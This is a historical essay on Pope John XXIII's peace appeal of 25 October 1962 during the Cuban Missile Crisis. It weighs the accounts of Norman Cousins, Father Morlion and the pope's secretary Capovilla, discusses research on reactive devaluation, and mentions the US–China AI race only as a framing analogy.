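# Pope John XXIII, the Cuban Missile Crisis and Pacem in terris: Papal Mediation Between Great Powers and Its Use for the AI Race

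## The crisis, the Holy See and the private go-betweens in 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet government had secretly sent to Cuba. On 25 October, three days after President John F. Kennedy revealed the missiles on television, Pope John XXIII broadcast a radio message for peace. By then, private go-betweens had asked both sides whether they would welcome papal help. On 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Over the following months the American magazine editor Norman Cousins carried messages between the Vatican, Moscow and Washington.

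What can a pope with no army contribute when two nuclear powers confront each other? A similar question arises today in the AI race, the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first. Any lesson from 1962 depends on what the pope and his intermediaries did and when they did it.

### The crisis in outline

Kennedy had installed a secret taping system in the White House that summer, so the American deliberations are unusually well documented. The dates of the main steps below come from Coleman's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, except for the date of the appeal.

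| October 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | A U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographs missile sites in Cuba. |
| 16 | Kennedy sees the photographs and gathers the advisers who become ExComm, the group with whom he manages the crisis. |
| 18 | The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tells Kennedy in the Oval Office that Moscow has no intention of putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy knows this to be false and does not let on. |
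| 21 | By this date Kennedy has decided against a surprise air strike and chosen a naval blockade of arms shipments to Cuba, under the milder name of "quarantine". |
| 22 | Kennedy announces the discovery and the quarantine on television at 7 p.m. |
| 25 | John XXIII broadcasts the appeal. At the United Nations, the American and Soviet ambassadors clash in front of television cameras. |
| 27 | A missile battery under Soviet command shoots down an American spy plane over Cuba and kills the pilot. |
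| 28 | Khrushchev promises over Radio Moscow to dismantle the weapons and ship them home. |

During the crisis, Strategic Air Command, which controlled most American nuclear weapons, went to DEFCON 2, the last alert level before nuclear war, and kept one-eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air around the clock. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet forces in Cuba. At the end of October it had found 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles there, and it estimated that there were 17,000 to 22,000 Soviet troops when there were about 42,000.

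Under the settlement, Khrushchev would remove the missiles and help provide assurance that they would not return, and Kennedy would give assurances that the United States would not invade Cuba. Kennedy also agreed to remove medium-range missiles under NATO command from Turkey, on condition that this promise stayed secret. But Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, refused to admit inspectors, and the quarantine stayed in force until an agreement of 20 November that also covered Soviet IL-28 bombers.

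The secret promise on Turkey makes the pope's role harder to judge. Khrushchev appeared to the public to have given up his missiles for little more than a pledge not to invade Cuba, so a respected outsider's call for restraint could plausibly have made the retreat easier to explain. But the promise on Turkey had military value, which gave him a reason to settle whether or not the pope had spoken.

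### The Holy See as a diplomatic actor

*Foreign Policy Doctrine of the Holy See in the Cold War Europe* (Vukicevic, 2018) distinguishes three things that people call "the Vatican". The Roman Catholic Church, as a religious body, is not a subject of international law. Vatican City is a small territory that became a state in 1929 and exists mainly to guarantee the pope's independence from any other government. The Holy See is the Church's government under the pope, and is the body that signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors. Because the pope rules it as an absolute monarch, its foreign policy can change noticeably when a new pope takes office.

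The Holy See's modern position rests partly on the Lateran Treaty, which it signed with Italy in 1929. Italy recognised the Holy See's sovereignty in international matters and its right to send and receive envoys, and promised to let all states, including those at war, correspond freely with it. In return, the Holy See agreed in Article 24 to take no part in "temporal rivalries" between other states unless the parties make "a mutual appeal" to its "pacific mission", though it kept the right to exercise its moral and spiritual power. On a plain reading, a pope may call publicly for peace whenever he likes, but he should help to settle the terms only if both sides ask.

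In 1962 the Holy See had diplomatic relations with neither superpower. It now has them with 184 states, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026). The Holy See Mission's *Countries and Multi-lateral Organizations with which the Holy See has Diplomatic Relations* dates relations with the United States from 10 January 1984 and with the Russian Federation from 9 December 2009. American ties with the Papal States had lapsed in 1867. ADST, an American oral-history archive of diplomacy, records that many Americans, including some Catholics, opposed restoring relations because they thought an embassy would undermine the separation of church and state. The subject was delicate for Kennedy, the first Catholic president.

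In October 1962 the Holy See could neither threaten nor pay anyone, and it had no embassy in Washington or Moscow. Joseph Stalin had famously asked how many divisions the pope had, and his question was a fair summary of these limits. But the Holy See could address the public in both countries, and it could pass messages if someone was willing to carry them.

Outside parties can help rivals to different degrees. *Good offices* means helping them into contact without proposing terms. *Mediation* includes proposing or shaping terms. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mediation, International Law*, the mediator takes part in the discussions and may suggest solutions. The United Nations also makes consent part of the definition. Its guidance, quoted in the United Nations University's *International Mediation* (2017), describes a third party assisting the others "with their consent", a condition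 close to the one in the Lateran Treaty. Practitioners use the words more loosely. *A Manual for UN Mediators*, from the UN training institute UNITAR, reproduces a description of the Secretary-General's good offices that ranges "from direct mediation to merely passing a message". The narrower usage is more helpful for 1962 because it distinguishes carrying a message from shaping a deal.

A *back channel* is a private route for messages between governments outside their official diplomacy, such as the one the White House ran through officials at the Soviet embassy in Washington during the crisis. *Track II* talks are between private citizens of rival states, on matters their governments dispute. The participants normally exchange views and report home, but they can become a back channel if their governments start using them to pass messages.

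### Rome and Moscow before the crisis

Relations between the Holy See and the Soviet Union had been bad for most of the preceding two decades. *New Research on Cold War Catholicism* (Doino, 2012) summarises research by the church historian Karim Schelkens on what damaged them most, the Soviet treatment of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, which had been in communion with Rome since the 1590s. Soviet authorities arrested its bishops in April 1945, including Archbishop Josyf Slipyj. In March 1946 the Kremlin staged an assembly that made some 200 of the church's priests renounce Rome and join the Russian Orthodox Church. Slipyj was still a prisoner in October 1962.

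Pope Pius XII, who reigned from 1939 to 1958, was a firm anti-communist. He condemned the persecution in a formal letter in December 1945, and Vukicevic credits him with an important role in keeping the communists from winning the Italian election of 1948. In 1949 he excommunicated Catholics who "knowingly and freely" supported communism. Soviet propagandists accused him of having backed Hitler's invasion and of plotting a new war, and Eastern bloc propaganda called him "the Coca-Cola Pope".

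Pius XII was anti-communist, but he also opposed the nuclear arms race. The freelance writer Dimitri Cavalli points out that Pius urged an end to atomic tests in his Christmas message of 1955 and, at Easter 1956, called the arms race "homicidal and suicidal madness". Popes had therefore called for nuclear restraint before 1962, but Moscow's willingness to applaud such a call was new.

John XXIII had spent years as a papal diplomat in Bulgaria, Turkey and France before his election in October 1958 at the age of 76. Vukicevic places the first signs of a thaw in 1960, when the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* printed one of his appeals for peace. In November 1961, nearly a year before the missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador to Italy passed on Khrushchev's good wishes for the pope's eightieth birthday. In the message, which Catholic News Agency (2014) reproduces, Khrushchev wished him success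 in contributing to peace and to "the solution of international problems through candid pronouncements". John XXIII wrote his thanks by hand, with wishes for "the entire Russian people", and the papal ambassador to Italy delivered them.

The Holy See and Moscow had been in contact before their exchange of 1961. Vukicevic mentions an agreement on famine relief in 1922, and in the 1950s Time reported that the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Rome paid a 15-minute courtesy call on the papal ambassador, who accepted two "peace" documents and lectured his visitor on religious freedom. Catholic News Agency is therefore wrong to call the 1961 exchange the first communication between the two since the 1917 revolution. The exchange stands out for its warmth and for the rank of the people behind it.

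More practical contacts followed in 1962, when the papal and Soviet ambassadors in Ankara negotiated over whether bishops from Lithuania and Latvia could attend the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that opened in Rome on 11 October. The Holy See also wanted observers from the Orthodox churches, which had agreed in 1961 to act together. The Moscow Patriarchate, which leads the Russian Orthodox Church, at first opposed sending anyone, but then dealt with Rome directly and became the only Orthodox church with observers at the first session. The Criterion's *Signficant developments follow opening of council* (1962), a report in an American Catholic newspaper, ranked the "dramatic arrival" of the two Russians among the main events of the Council's first days. Ukrainian Catholic bishops in exile were, in Schelkens's account, "deeply shocked" by their presence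 while Slipyj remained in captivity.

The Russian church could hardly have sent the observers against the Kremlin's wishes. The Soviet state had renewed its persecution of the Orthodox in 1958 while expecting their clergy to serve its interests abroad. The observers were therefore a political signal as well as a religious one, though its meaning is open to dispute. Cavalli argues that only Moscow had changed. John XXIII renewed the 1949 decree against communism in 1959, and Cavalli believes Khrushchev courted him in the hope that he might soften the new Catholic president in Washington. Cavalli is right that doctrine had not changed, and the suggested motive is plausible, though Cavalli cites no Soviet document for it. But the argument understates how much the Holy See's conduct had changed. Pius XII received 10 heads of state in 19 years, while John XXIII received 34 in less than five, and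 Rome sought out the Russian observers.

Roccucci (2015), in *Moscow and the Vatican's Ostpolitik in the 1960s and 1970s*, argues more convincingly that Soviet officials were divided. The KGB and the state council that supervised religion saw the Vatican's friendliness as a new way to strengthen Catholicism on Soviet territory. Foreign policy officials watched papal statements on peace for anything that suited Soviet aims. Moscow and the Vatican found each other useful enough to maintain limited contact.

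On 12 October, the day after the Council opened, John XXIII told the visiting diplomatic missions in the Sistine Chapel that heads of state would answer to God for the fate of nations, and asked them to heed the "anguished cry" for peace. He spoke two days before the U-2 flight that discovered the missiles, so he cannot have been responding to their discovery, although Bordoni's *John XXIII's appeal to States to heed "anguished cry for peace"* sets the speech amid the unfolding crisis. The speech shows that he was already pressing this theme on governments before he had any particular emergency in view.

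### Cousins, Morlion and the Dartmouth conferences

Norman Cousins edited the *Saturday Review*, an American weekly. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he recalled that President Dwight Eisenhower asked him in 1959 to find out whether informed American and Soviet citizens could hold regular talks. According to Cousins, Eisenhower reasoned that diplomats take fixed positions early because any conciliatory remark may look like weakness, while private citizens could explore a question without risk to either government and tell the diplomats if they saw a way forward.

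The result was the Dartmouth conferences, named after the New Hampshire college that hosted the first one. They are an early example of Track II diplomacy, although "private" meant something different on the Soviet side. The playwright Alexander Korneichuk, who had led the Soviet delegation, was a personal friend of Khrushchev.

Father Felix Morlion was a Belgian Dominican who had fled the German invasion. He ran Pro Deo, a university in Rome that taught journalism, film and business alongside Christian philosophy. A profile in *Time* from the early 1950s describes him as large, restless and keen to experiment, with American donors. He held no diplomatic post but could telephone Vatican diplomats. Cousins (1971), in *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, dates his acquaintance with Morlion to March 1962, when Morlion visited the New York office of Cousins's magazine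 and spoke of the pope's wish to "help save the peace".

The third Dartmouth conference met at Andover, Massachusetts, on the evening of Kennedy's television speech. The Americans offered to put the Soviet delegates on the next plane home, but the delegates said they would stay if their hosts would. Morlion joined them during the week. Before the appeal, he, Cousins and a Soviet delegate telephoned the Vatican, the White House and Moscow from the conference (the Andover contacts). Morlion thought each government might accept from an outsider a proposal it would automatically reject from its rival.

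Much of what is known about these calls comes from Cousins, who wrote nine years later and was not always careful with detail. He dates Kennedy's speech to Sunday 21 October, and in 1986 he again placed it on a Sunday, but Kennedy spoke on Monday 22 October. These errors do not discredit Cousins, but his account needs checking against other records wherever the order of events matters.

### Three views of the papal contribution

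Many writers hold that the appeal helped to end the crisis. *A War Prevented*, a Catholic account in Crisis Magazine, argues that the pope gave Khrushchev "a way out", because a leader who withdrew after such a plea would look like a man of peace and not a coward. Doino attributes a similar opinion to many historians.

Others think the crisis would have ended much the same way without the pope. Coleman traces the agreement to the secret letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev and to even more secret contacts through the Soviet embassy. If those exchanges and the threat of American force were enough to move Khrushchev, the pope's appeal was at most convenient for him.

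It is also possible that the papacy's real contribution came in the months after October. The evidence is Cousins's journeys, the release of Slipyj in early 1963 and *Pacem in terris*, the encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope) that John XXIII issued that April. Soviet documents, as well as Cousins's memories, bear on this. *Relations Between the Soviet Union and the Vatican, According to Soviet Documents* (Iancu, 2024) examines archival papers on Khrushchev's attitude to relations with the Vatican and on his conversation with Cousins. This view is compatible with either of the others, since an appeal that did nothing to move the missiles could still have persuaded Khrushchev that the pope was worth talking to.

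## How the papal appeal of 25 October 1962 came about

### The telephone calls from Andover

Most of what historians know about the Andover contacts goes back to Norman Cousins. Galavotti (2024), in *Il diario del Concilio Vaticano II di Loris Francesco Capovilla*, an edition of notes by the pope's secretary, still names Cousins as the basic source for the Vatican's intervention and lists later historians, Schelkens among them, who took the story from him. In 1971 Cousins described the following sequence:

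1. Morlion told some members of both delegations that the pope could and should intervene. They encouraged him, and he telephoned the Vatican.
2. A few hours later Morlion reported that the pope was intensely worried and wanted to help if both parties agreed. He also brought a question. Would they accept a proposal under which the Soviet Union withdrew its military shipping and the United States withdrew its blockade?
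3. Cousins telephoned the White House and put the question to Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest advisers, who consulted the president. Kennedy welcomed the pope's offer, as he would any initiative that might prevent escalation. But he could not encourage the pope to think that the proposal dealt with the central issue, which was the missiles already in Cuba. Those had to go, and soon.
4. Cousins gave this answer to Morlion, who telephoned the Vatican again.
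5. Morlion also consulted the leaders of the Soviet delegation. One of them telephoned Moscow and reported that the proposal was "completely acceptable" to Khrushchev.
6. The next day the pope issued the appeal, without mentioning either the shipping or the blockade. Cousins attributed the omission to Kennedy's reservations.

The answers differed because the exchange would have suited the Soviets much better than the Americans. Khrushchev would have stopped sending weapons and Kennedy would have lifted the blockade, but the missiles already on the island would have stayed there. U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, publicly proposed a similar pause that week, and it troubled the Americans for the same reason.

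If Cousins was right, the Holy See briefly attempted mediation in the strict sense, because it put terms to both sides. It did so privately, through Morlion, and dropped the terms after Kennedy objected. The pope's condition that both parties agree to his involvement is close to the rule in the Lateran Treaty, although the two governments did not make the joint request that the treaty describes.

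It is less clear who devised the terms. Cousins heard them from Morlion, who may have been passing on a question from the pope or from an official in the Secretariat of State, the department that runs the Holy See's diplomacy. Morlion may instead have suggested the exchange himself in the first call. The evidence for the Soviet answer is also weaker than for the American one. Cousins spoke to Sorensen directly, but he named neither the Soviet delegate who telephoned nor the person who replied from Moscow. He learned Khrushchev's opinion at third hand at best.

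Cousins gave no calendar date for the calls, and he put Kennedy's speech a day too early, so counting forward from his date for the speech misdates everything that followed. Counting back from the broadcast is more reliable. It went out at noon in Rome on 25 October, or 7 a.m. in Massachusetts, and Cousins placed the calls on the previous day, so they probably took place on 24 October. Even if Morlion's first call came earlier, the whole exchange has to fit into the 60 hours between Kennedy's speech and the broadcast. Rome was five hours ahead of Washington, so an answer that Sorensen gave in the afternoon would have reached the Vatican in the evening or at night. The pope would then have had only hours to settle on a text without terms.

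### Who made the first move

Later accounts disagree about who began the exchange and when the pope spoke. Messenger of Saint Anthony's *An unusual alliance* (2003) draws on conversations with the pope's secretary, Loris Capovilla, who was then nearly 88. The blog post *John XXIII and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) reports the account in Meriol Trevor's biography of the pope. Giansoldati (2022), in the Italian newspaper *Il Messaggero*, refers to a book edited by Marco Roncalli and Ettore Malnati. Vatican Radio's *An historical perspective* (2012) and Crisis Magazine cite no sources for their versions.

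| Account | Who made the first move | When the pope broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Cousins | Morlion, who telephoned the Vatican from Andover | The day after the calls |
| Vatican Radio | Kennedy, who contacted Cousins on 23 October | 24 October |
| Crisis Magazine | Kennedy, who sent the pope a message | The day after the embassies received the text |
| Messenger of Saint Anthony | Kennedy, who sent Cousins to Rome | The afternoon of 25 October |
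| *John XXIII and the Cuban Missile Crisis* | Cousins, who telephoned the Vatican on 24 October | 25 October |
| Giansoldati | The Vatican, which asked a Dominican to sound out both sides | 25 October in one passage, the night of 23–24 October in another |

The story that Kennedy turned to the pope is popular in the Catholic press, but none of these accounts cites a letter, a telegram or a witness in the White House. *The quiet diplomacy of the Vatican* (2015), an editorial in the British Catholic weekly The Tablet, says Kennedy "quietly approached" John XXIII for help. Two of the accounts say Kennedy's request went through Cousins, but Cousins recalled no such request. By his account, the first contact with the White House was the call to Sorensen, after Morlion had already spoken to Rome. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US Soviet Understanding* also reports Cousins's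 recollection that the role of intermediary grew out of discussions at the conference.

The account in Messenger of Saint Anthony is the most detailed and the easiest to check. It has Cousins arriving at 11 p.m. on 24 October at the home of Monsignor Igino Cardinale, the Vatican's chief of protocol, to warn of nuclear war. But by his own account, Cousins spent the crisis at the conference in Massachusetts. He visited Cardinale at home one evening in December 1962, on his way to see Khrushchev, and the article has probably moved this visit back to October. It also dates both the October visit and the later meeting with Khrushchev to 1963, so its dates need to be confirmed by other sources.

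Kennedy also had a political reason not to ask for papal help. Galavotti observes that having a Catholic in the White House was more a complication for the Vatican than an advantage. A cautious president might still have made such a request through a private citizen because it would leave no trace, so the lack of a record in the files does not rule this out. The simpler explanation is that Kennedy told Morlion's group that papal help would be welcome, and later writers described this as a request.

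According to Giansoldati, the Russian scholar Anatoly Krasikov, the first Vatican correspondent of the Soviet news agency Tass, searched archives in Washington in 2000. He found a telegram in which the American ambassador in Rome informed Washington of the pope's initiative, but no record of how American leaders discussed it. Krasikov concluded that Kennedy had hidden any reaction for fear of seeming to follow the pope's orders. That is possible, but there might also be no record because Kennedy's advisers gave the matter little thought. The telegram makes a formal request from Kennedy less likely, since the embassy reported the initiative to Washington as news. It is not evidence for or against a private approach that bypassed the embassy.

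A smaller problem with Trevor's version, in which Cousins telephoned the Vatican and proposed an appeal, is that Cousins credited Morlion with the idea, though he had every reason to claim it himself. Trevor may have merged the two men's calls. Other parts of the story fit well enough. The pope at first worried about offending the Soviet side, Cousins assured him that each government could check the terms beforehand, and the pope worked on the message until midnight on 24 October.

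Giansoldati's and Cousins's accounts differ mainly in where they begin. If Morlion called first and the Vatican then asked him to test the proposal to halt shipping in exchange for lifting the blockade, each account can be right about the part it describes. They also differ on Kennedy's answer. In Giansoldati's account, the White House confirmed that it would lift the blockade if the Soviets dismantled the launch sites, while Cousins reported only Kennedy's demand that the missiles be removed. That offer closely resembles the eventual settlement, so someone may have added it to the account of the earlier conversation in hindsight.

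Morlion therefore has the best claim to have started the exchange, on the word of a participant who gained nothing by crediting him. There is little independent support for this. Vassar College's *October 19, 1972* (1972), an entry in the college's chronology about a lecture Morlion gave there, describes him as the intermediary between the pope and Kennedy in their dealings with Khrushchev. But the lecture came a year after Cousins's article, and the description may well have come from Morlion himself. John XXIII might also have spoken without prompting, as he had on 12 October. The calls from Andover gave him some assurance that neither government would resent an appeal.

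### What the pope's secretary wrote at the time

The closest contemporary witness is Capovilla, who lived and worked beside the pope. In October 1962 he kept a daily diary and a separate record of the Second Vatican Council, which he wrote in a notebook that John XXIII had given him. The Council record runs from 11 to 25 October, with gaps, and fills only seven of the notebook's 78 pages. Galavotti published it in full, with extracts from the daily diary for the same dates.

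These notes also have limits. Capovilla wrote in the daily diary on 20 October that he was beginning separate notes on the Council, but the notebook's first entry is dated 11 October. Galavotti suggests that he may have written up the opening days afterwards. The entries that matter here come after 20 October, so they are more likely to have been written on the days they describe. Capovilla was also loyal to the pope and knew foreign governments' views only through colleagues. But he was not writing for publication, and there was not yet a legend for him to defend.

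The Council notes for 23 October deal only with the bishops' debate on the liturgy. In the daily diary, Capovilla added that the pope, who was following the debate from his apartment, was a little drowsy. On 24 October John XXIII rested after Mass and then listened to three hours of speeches. In the passage Galavotti quotes from the pope's own diary for that day, he wrote about whether priests should go on using Latin. Capovilla's daily diary for 24 October first mentions the appeal, briefly noting that a message for "Cuba" was in preparation. The next day Capovilla recorded that the pope had taped the message of peace and that Vatican Radio had transmitted it at 12 o'clock.

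The last entry in the Council notes, for 25 October, is fuller. Capovilla again gave noon as the hour of the broadcast. He praised the Secretariat of State's work during the crisis and wrote that the pope was praying a great deal. He added that Archbishop Angelo Dell'Acqua, the second-ranking official in the Secretariat, had told him that both Washington and Moscow had welcomed the pope's words.

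These entries date the broadcast to 25 October, and the best evidence from other sources strongly supports them. The official French text, *Message du Pape Jean XXIII pour la paix* (Jean XXIII, 1962), is dated Thursday 25 October. In his Christmas message two months later (Holy See, 1962), the pope referred to "our radio message of 25 October last". Vatican Radio's *Blessed John XXIII and the Cuban missile crisis* (2014) also gives 25 October, which contradicts a page the station published two years earlier. The earlier page dates Kennedy's contact with Cousins to 23 October and the broadcast to "the next day", but offers no evidence for either date.

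Giansoldati's second date, 23–24 October, probably arose from a confusion between writing the message and broadcasting it. The Pietist Schoolman's *Peace on Earth* (2012) quotes the Catholic journalist Peter Steinfels, who drew on Peter Hebblethwaite's biography of the pope. According to Steinfels, the pope's secretary said that John XXIII spent the night of 23–24 October moving between his desk and his chapel as he composed the message.

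That night is doubtful even as the date of writing. Capovilla, the secretary in the story, noted at the time that the message was being prepared on 24 October. The evening of that day fits his note better and agrees with Trevor's biography and the order of the calls from Andover. Work may still have started earlier, since Capovilla credited the Secretariat with work over several days. The pope rested after Mass on 24 October, which might suggest a bad night, but he was also seriously ill. An X-ray in September had revealed an advanced stomach tumour.

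Capovilla was the man best placed to observe the Vatican that week, and his notes fit less well with the more dramatic retellings, which picture it in a state of emergency. On the day of the broadcast he wrote that people were not afraid and felt sure the spark would not catch. But Morlion had told the group at Andover that the pope was intensely apprehensive. Both reports can be accurate, because the pope may have prayed hard about a danger that those around him thought would pass. Capovilla held to his view for the rest of his life. In 1990 he wrote that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ever decided to start a war, though a false alarm might have set one off. In 1994 he said he did not remember people feeling that they stood on the edge of a precipice.

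Capovilla's entries do not settle who made the first move. He mentioned neither Morlion nor Cousins, and he wrote nothing about a request from Kennedy or a proposal to halt shipping in exchange for lifting the blockade. His praise for the Secretariat of State does suggest that officials there did much of the work, and that later writers have exaggerated how far the pope acted alone. No fuller Vatican record is available. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a page by the European international studies association AESI, nobody has yet published documents on the Vatican's dealings with Kennedy in those days.

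### What the appeal asked for and what it left out

John XXIII spoke in French, the traditional language of diplomacy. He opened with a prayer from the Book of Nehemiah, which he said rose to his "trembling lips". He said that the Council had just begun amid joy and hope, but that threatening clouds were again darkening the international horizon and spreading fear among millions of families.

The best-known lines of the appeal, which are also its emotional centre, came from an address the pope had given on 12 October, before the Americans had photographed any missile sites. He reminded his listeners of that address, given to the 86 diplomatic missions that had come for the opening of the Council, and repeated its plea that those who hold power should listen, hand on conscience, to the anguished cry for peace that rises from innocent children and old people, from individuals and communities.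 He then renewed this plea and begged "all those who govern" not to remain deaf to it.

The pope asked governments to do everything in their power to save the peace, and so spare the world a war whose terrible consequences nobody could foresee. He also asked them to keep negotiating. The French wording, *qu'ils continuent à traiter* ("let them continue to negotiate"), reads as if the two sides were already talking. He said that such an attitude would count as a testimony before each person's conscience and before history, and that it was a rule of wisdom and prudence to promote, encourage and accept talks "at all levels and at any time". He asked Christians, and all others who believe in God, only for prayer. He added that peace would last only if it rested on justice and fairness, and ended by blessing everyone who worked for it.

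The pope did not mention Cuba in the message, although Capovilla privately called it the message for "Cuba". He also did not name the United States or the Soviet Union, or refer to missiles, ships or the blockade. He did not set out terms, offer to mediate or say who had caused the crisis.

Cousins's explanation, that the pope left out the terms because Kennedy had objected to them, is plausible, and the order of events supports it. But it explains only part of the vagueness. The reused passage was already general, and a pope who wanted to be heard in Moscow had his own reasons not to assign blame. Because the message neither included terms nor assigned blame, Khrushchev could accept it without admitting a fault, and Kennedy did not have to answer a papal demand to lift the blockade. The call for continued talks slightly favored Moscow, since work on the missile sites could have gone on during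 open-ended negotiations. Still, the pope set no timetable and did not ask anyone to suspend the blockade in the meantime.

Cousins's account also differs from the text of the appeal on one point. In his summary, the pope predicted that posterity would honour leaders who placed humanity before their own country. Cousins also recalled Dell'Acqua telling him in December that the pope, in his message during the crisis, had promised to go out of his way to praise such leaders. The appeal contains no such promise, and the nearest thing in it is the phrase about testimony before history.

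The promise probably comes from the general audience of 24 October, a day earlier, when John XXIII remarked that "the pope always speaks well of all statesmen" who try to meet one another to avoid war. Galavotti reads this as a signal to the Soviet government, which had until then regarded the Holy See as an extension of the Western bloc. If so, the pope sent the signal before the broadcast, and Cousins or Dell'Acqua later combined the two statements.

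AESI goes much further, claiming that immediately after the appeal John XXIII sent Khrushchev a separate letter, which *Pravda* published. It quotes a passage urging the Soviet leader to be "brave enough" to stop the ships carrying missiles, but gives no archive, date or issue of the newspaper. Such a letter would have singled out Soviet conduct, undermining the pope's care to avoid doing so in public. The letter should be left out of the account until someone produces it.

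AESI also suggests that the Vatican was involved in the mission of Ettore Bernabei, a confidant of the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani. Bernabei was in Washington on the morning of 27 October with a note accepting the removal of American missiles from a base in Italy. The offer would have been Italy's, and AESI infers the Vatican's part in it mainly from the timing.

### From the embassies to Pravda

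The Holy See delivered the text through the American and Soviet embassies to Italy. Catholic News Agency's *John XXIII and the beginning of the fall of the Iron Curtain* maintains that the pope used the same channel as in the 1961 exchange of birthday greetings, which had gone through the Soviet ambassador in Rome. This is reasonable, since the Soviet embassy was nearby and had already conveyed a papal message to Khrushchev.

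Several accounts report that both embassies received the text, but three of them almost certainly share a source and should be counted as one. Messenger of Saint Anthony in 2003, Crisis Magazine in 2011 and Catholic News Agency in 2014 all print the same English translation of the appeal's central passage, including the unusual phrase "loyal and open behaviour". The telegram that Krasikov found is separate evidence that the American embassy knew of the initiative, though Giansoldati does not say when the ambassador sent it.

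The governments probably saw the text before the public heard it, which makes the appeal look less spontaneous and more like a statement to which neither side had objected. Galavotti argues for advance delivery because Capovilla had already noted the favourable reactions on 25 October. This is suggestive but not decisive, since a quick response to the noon broadcast could have reached Dell'Acqua by the evening. Stronger evidence is that Capovilla, according to Galavotti, later confirmed in writing that the Vatican had sent the message ahead. Trevor's account of the pope's worry about offending the Soviets also supports advance delivery.

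Khrushchev's approval arrived at 7 a.m. on the day of the broadcast and Kennedy's at 11 a.m., according to Messenger of Saint Anthony, the only source that gives these times. If they are Rome times, the American reply came at 6 a.m. in Washington, which is early but possible during a crisis. The same article puts the broadcast in the afternoon, whereas Capovilla twice wrote that it was at noon. The article also reports that John XXIII found the first draft of the appeal too cold and diplomatic and rewrote all but its last three lines. The biblical opening and the long quotation from his own speech are consistent with that. But *Il cinquantesimo anniversario della Pacem in terris*, an article in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, records an almost identical complaint from the pope about the first draft of the encyclical. He may have made the same complaint about both drafts, or later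 accounts may have attached the story to the wrong document.

The same article cites a second Vatican witness to how the two governments received the appeal, Cardinal Amleto Cicognani, who headed the Secretariat of State. After *Pacem in terris* came out, he told the Jesuit editor Roberto Tucci that both Kennedy and Khrushchev had welcomed the appeal with great pleasure. Cicognani was better informed than Capovilla, but both men worked for the pope, and Cicognani was speaking months later. Khrushchev also thanked the pope himself, according to the part of Cousins's account that the Ukrainian magazine Patriyarkhat reprinted. The other evidence for Kennedy's reaction is what Sorensen told Cousins by telephone, before the text was final.

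*Pravda* printed the appeal on 26 October, the day after the broadcast and two days before Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Vatican Radio's 2012 page gives the headline as "We beg all rulers not to be deaf to the cry of humanity", which comes almost word for word from the message. Messenger of Saint Anthony and Catholic News Agency add that the appeal appeared on the front page, but both rely on the same source for this. Galavotti notes that the *New York Times* also carried the message on 26 October.

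## The case that the appeal helped Khrushchev retreat

Writers who credit the pope point first to the timing. *Pravda* printed the appeal on 26 October, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles two days later. Ronald Rychlak, an American law professor, concludes in his Crisis Magazine account that John XXIII "helped bring the superpowers back from the edge of war". The appeal could have helped without persuading Khrushchev that the missiles were a mistake, because he may already have wanted to remove them and needed only a way to do so without seeming to surrender to an American threat.

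Vatican publications make similar claims with varying confidence. Vatican City State's *The Pope of Peace and Dialogue with Everyone* calls the pope's words "strongly persuasive on the consciences" of Kennedy and Khrushchev. In 2014 Vatican Radio spoke of his "instrumental role in helping world leaders back away gracefully". *May the earth be freed from violence* (2022), in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, says John XXIII intervened "to avert the nuclear threat", which could describe either his aim or his achievement. Another 2022 article in the newspaper, printed two weeks earlier, more cautiously mentions his intervention as one among others. AESI makes the boldest claim, dating the easing of tension from Khrushchev's receipt of the papal letter that nobody has produced.

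Cousins, the main witness, claimed less than most of those who rely on him. He called his whole account "hardly more than an asterisk to history". He wrote that the appeal made headlines around the world and that Khrushchev announced the withdrawal "at week's end", but he did not say that the appeal led to the withdrawal.

The appeal could have helped in three ways, which these accounts tend not to distinguish. A government may accept a proposal from an outsider that it would refuse from an enemy. A respected figure who condemns war may make it harder for either side to attack first. Public praise for the leader who gives way may make a retreat look like statesmanship.

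### Proposals from an outsider

Morlion hoped that a papal proposal would get around people's tendency to think less of an offer when it appears to come from an opponent. Psychologists later tested this tendency and called it *reactive devaluation*, an idea Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger introduced in 1988.

In the first experiment, Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear arms reductions by both superpowers, changing only whom they credited with the plan. When they credited President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent of respondents thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure fell to 80 percent for unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Crediting a neutral source instead of Gorbachev therefore closed 36 points of the 46-point gap between him and Reagan.

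A related study at Stanford University suggests that neutrality may not be enough. Students who were arguing with the university over its investments in apartheid South Africa rated its eventual plan for selling the investments more highly while the plan was hypothetical than after the university had announced it. An offer can apparently lose some of its appeal just by being made. Ross (1995) returned to the subject in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, which appeared in a book about why disputes are hard to settle.

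Later researchers found the same effect with real peace plans. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews liked a plan written by the Israeli government less when they believed Palestinians had proposed it. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Jewish "hawks", but not Jewish "doves", also distrusted a proposal from their own dovish government. A third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who they think offered them.

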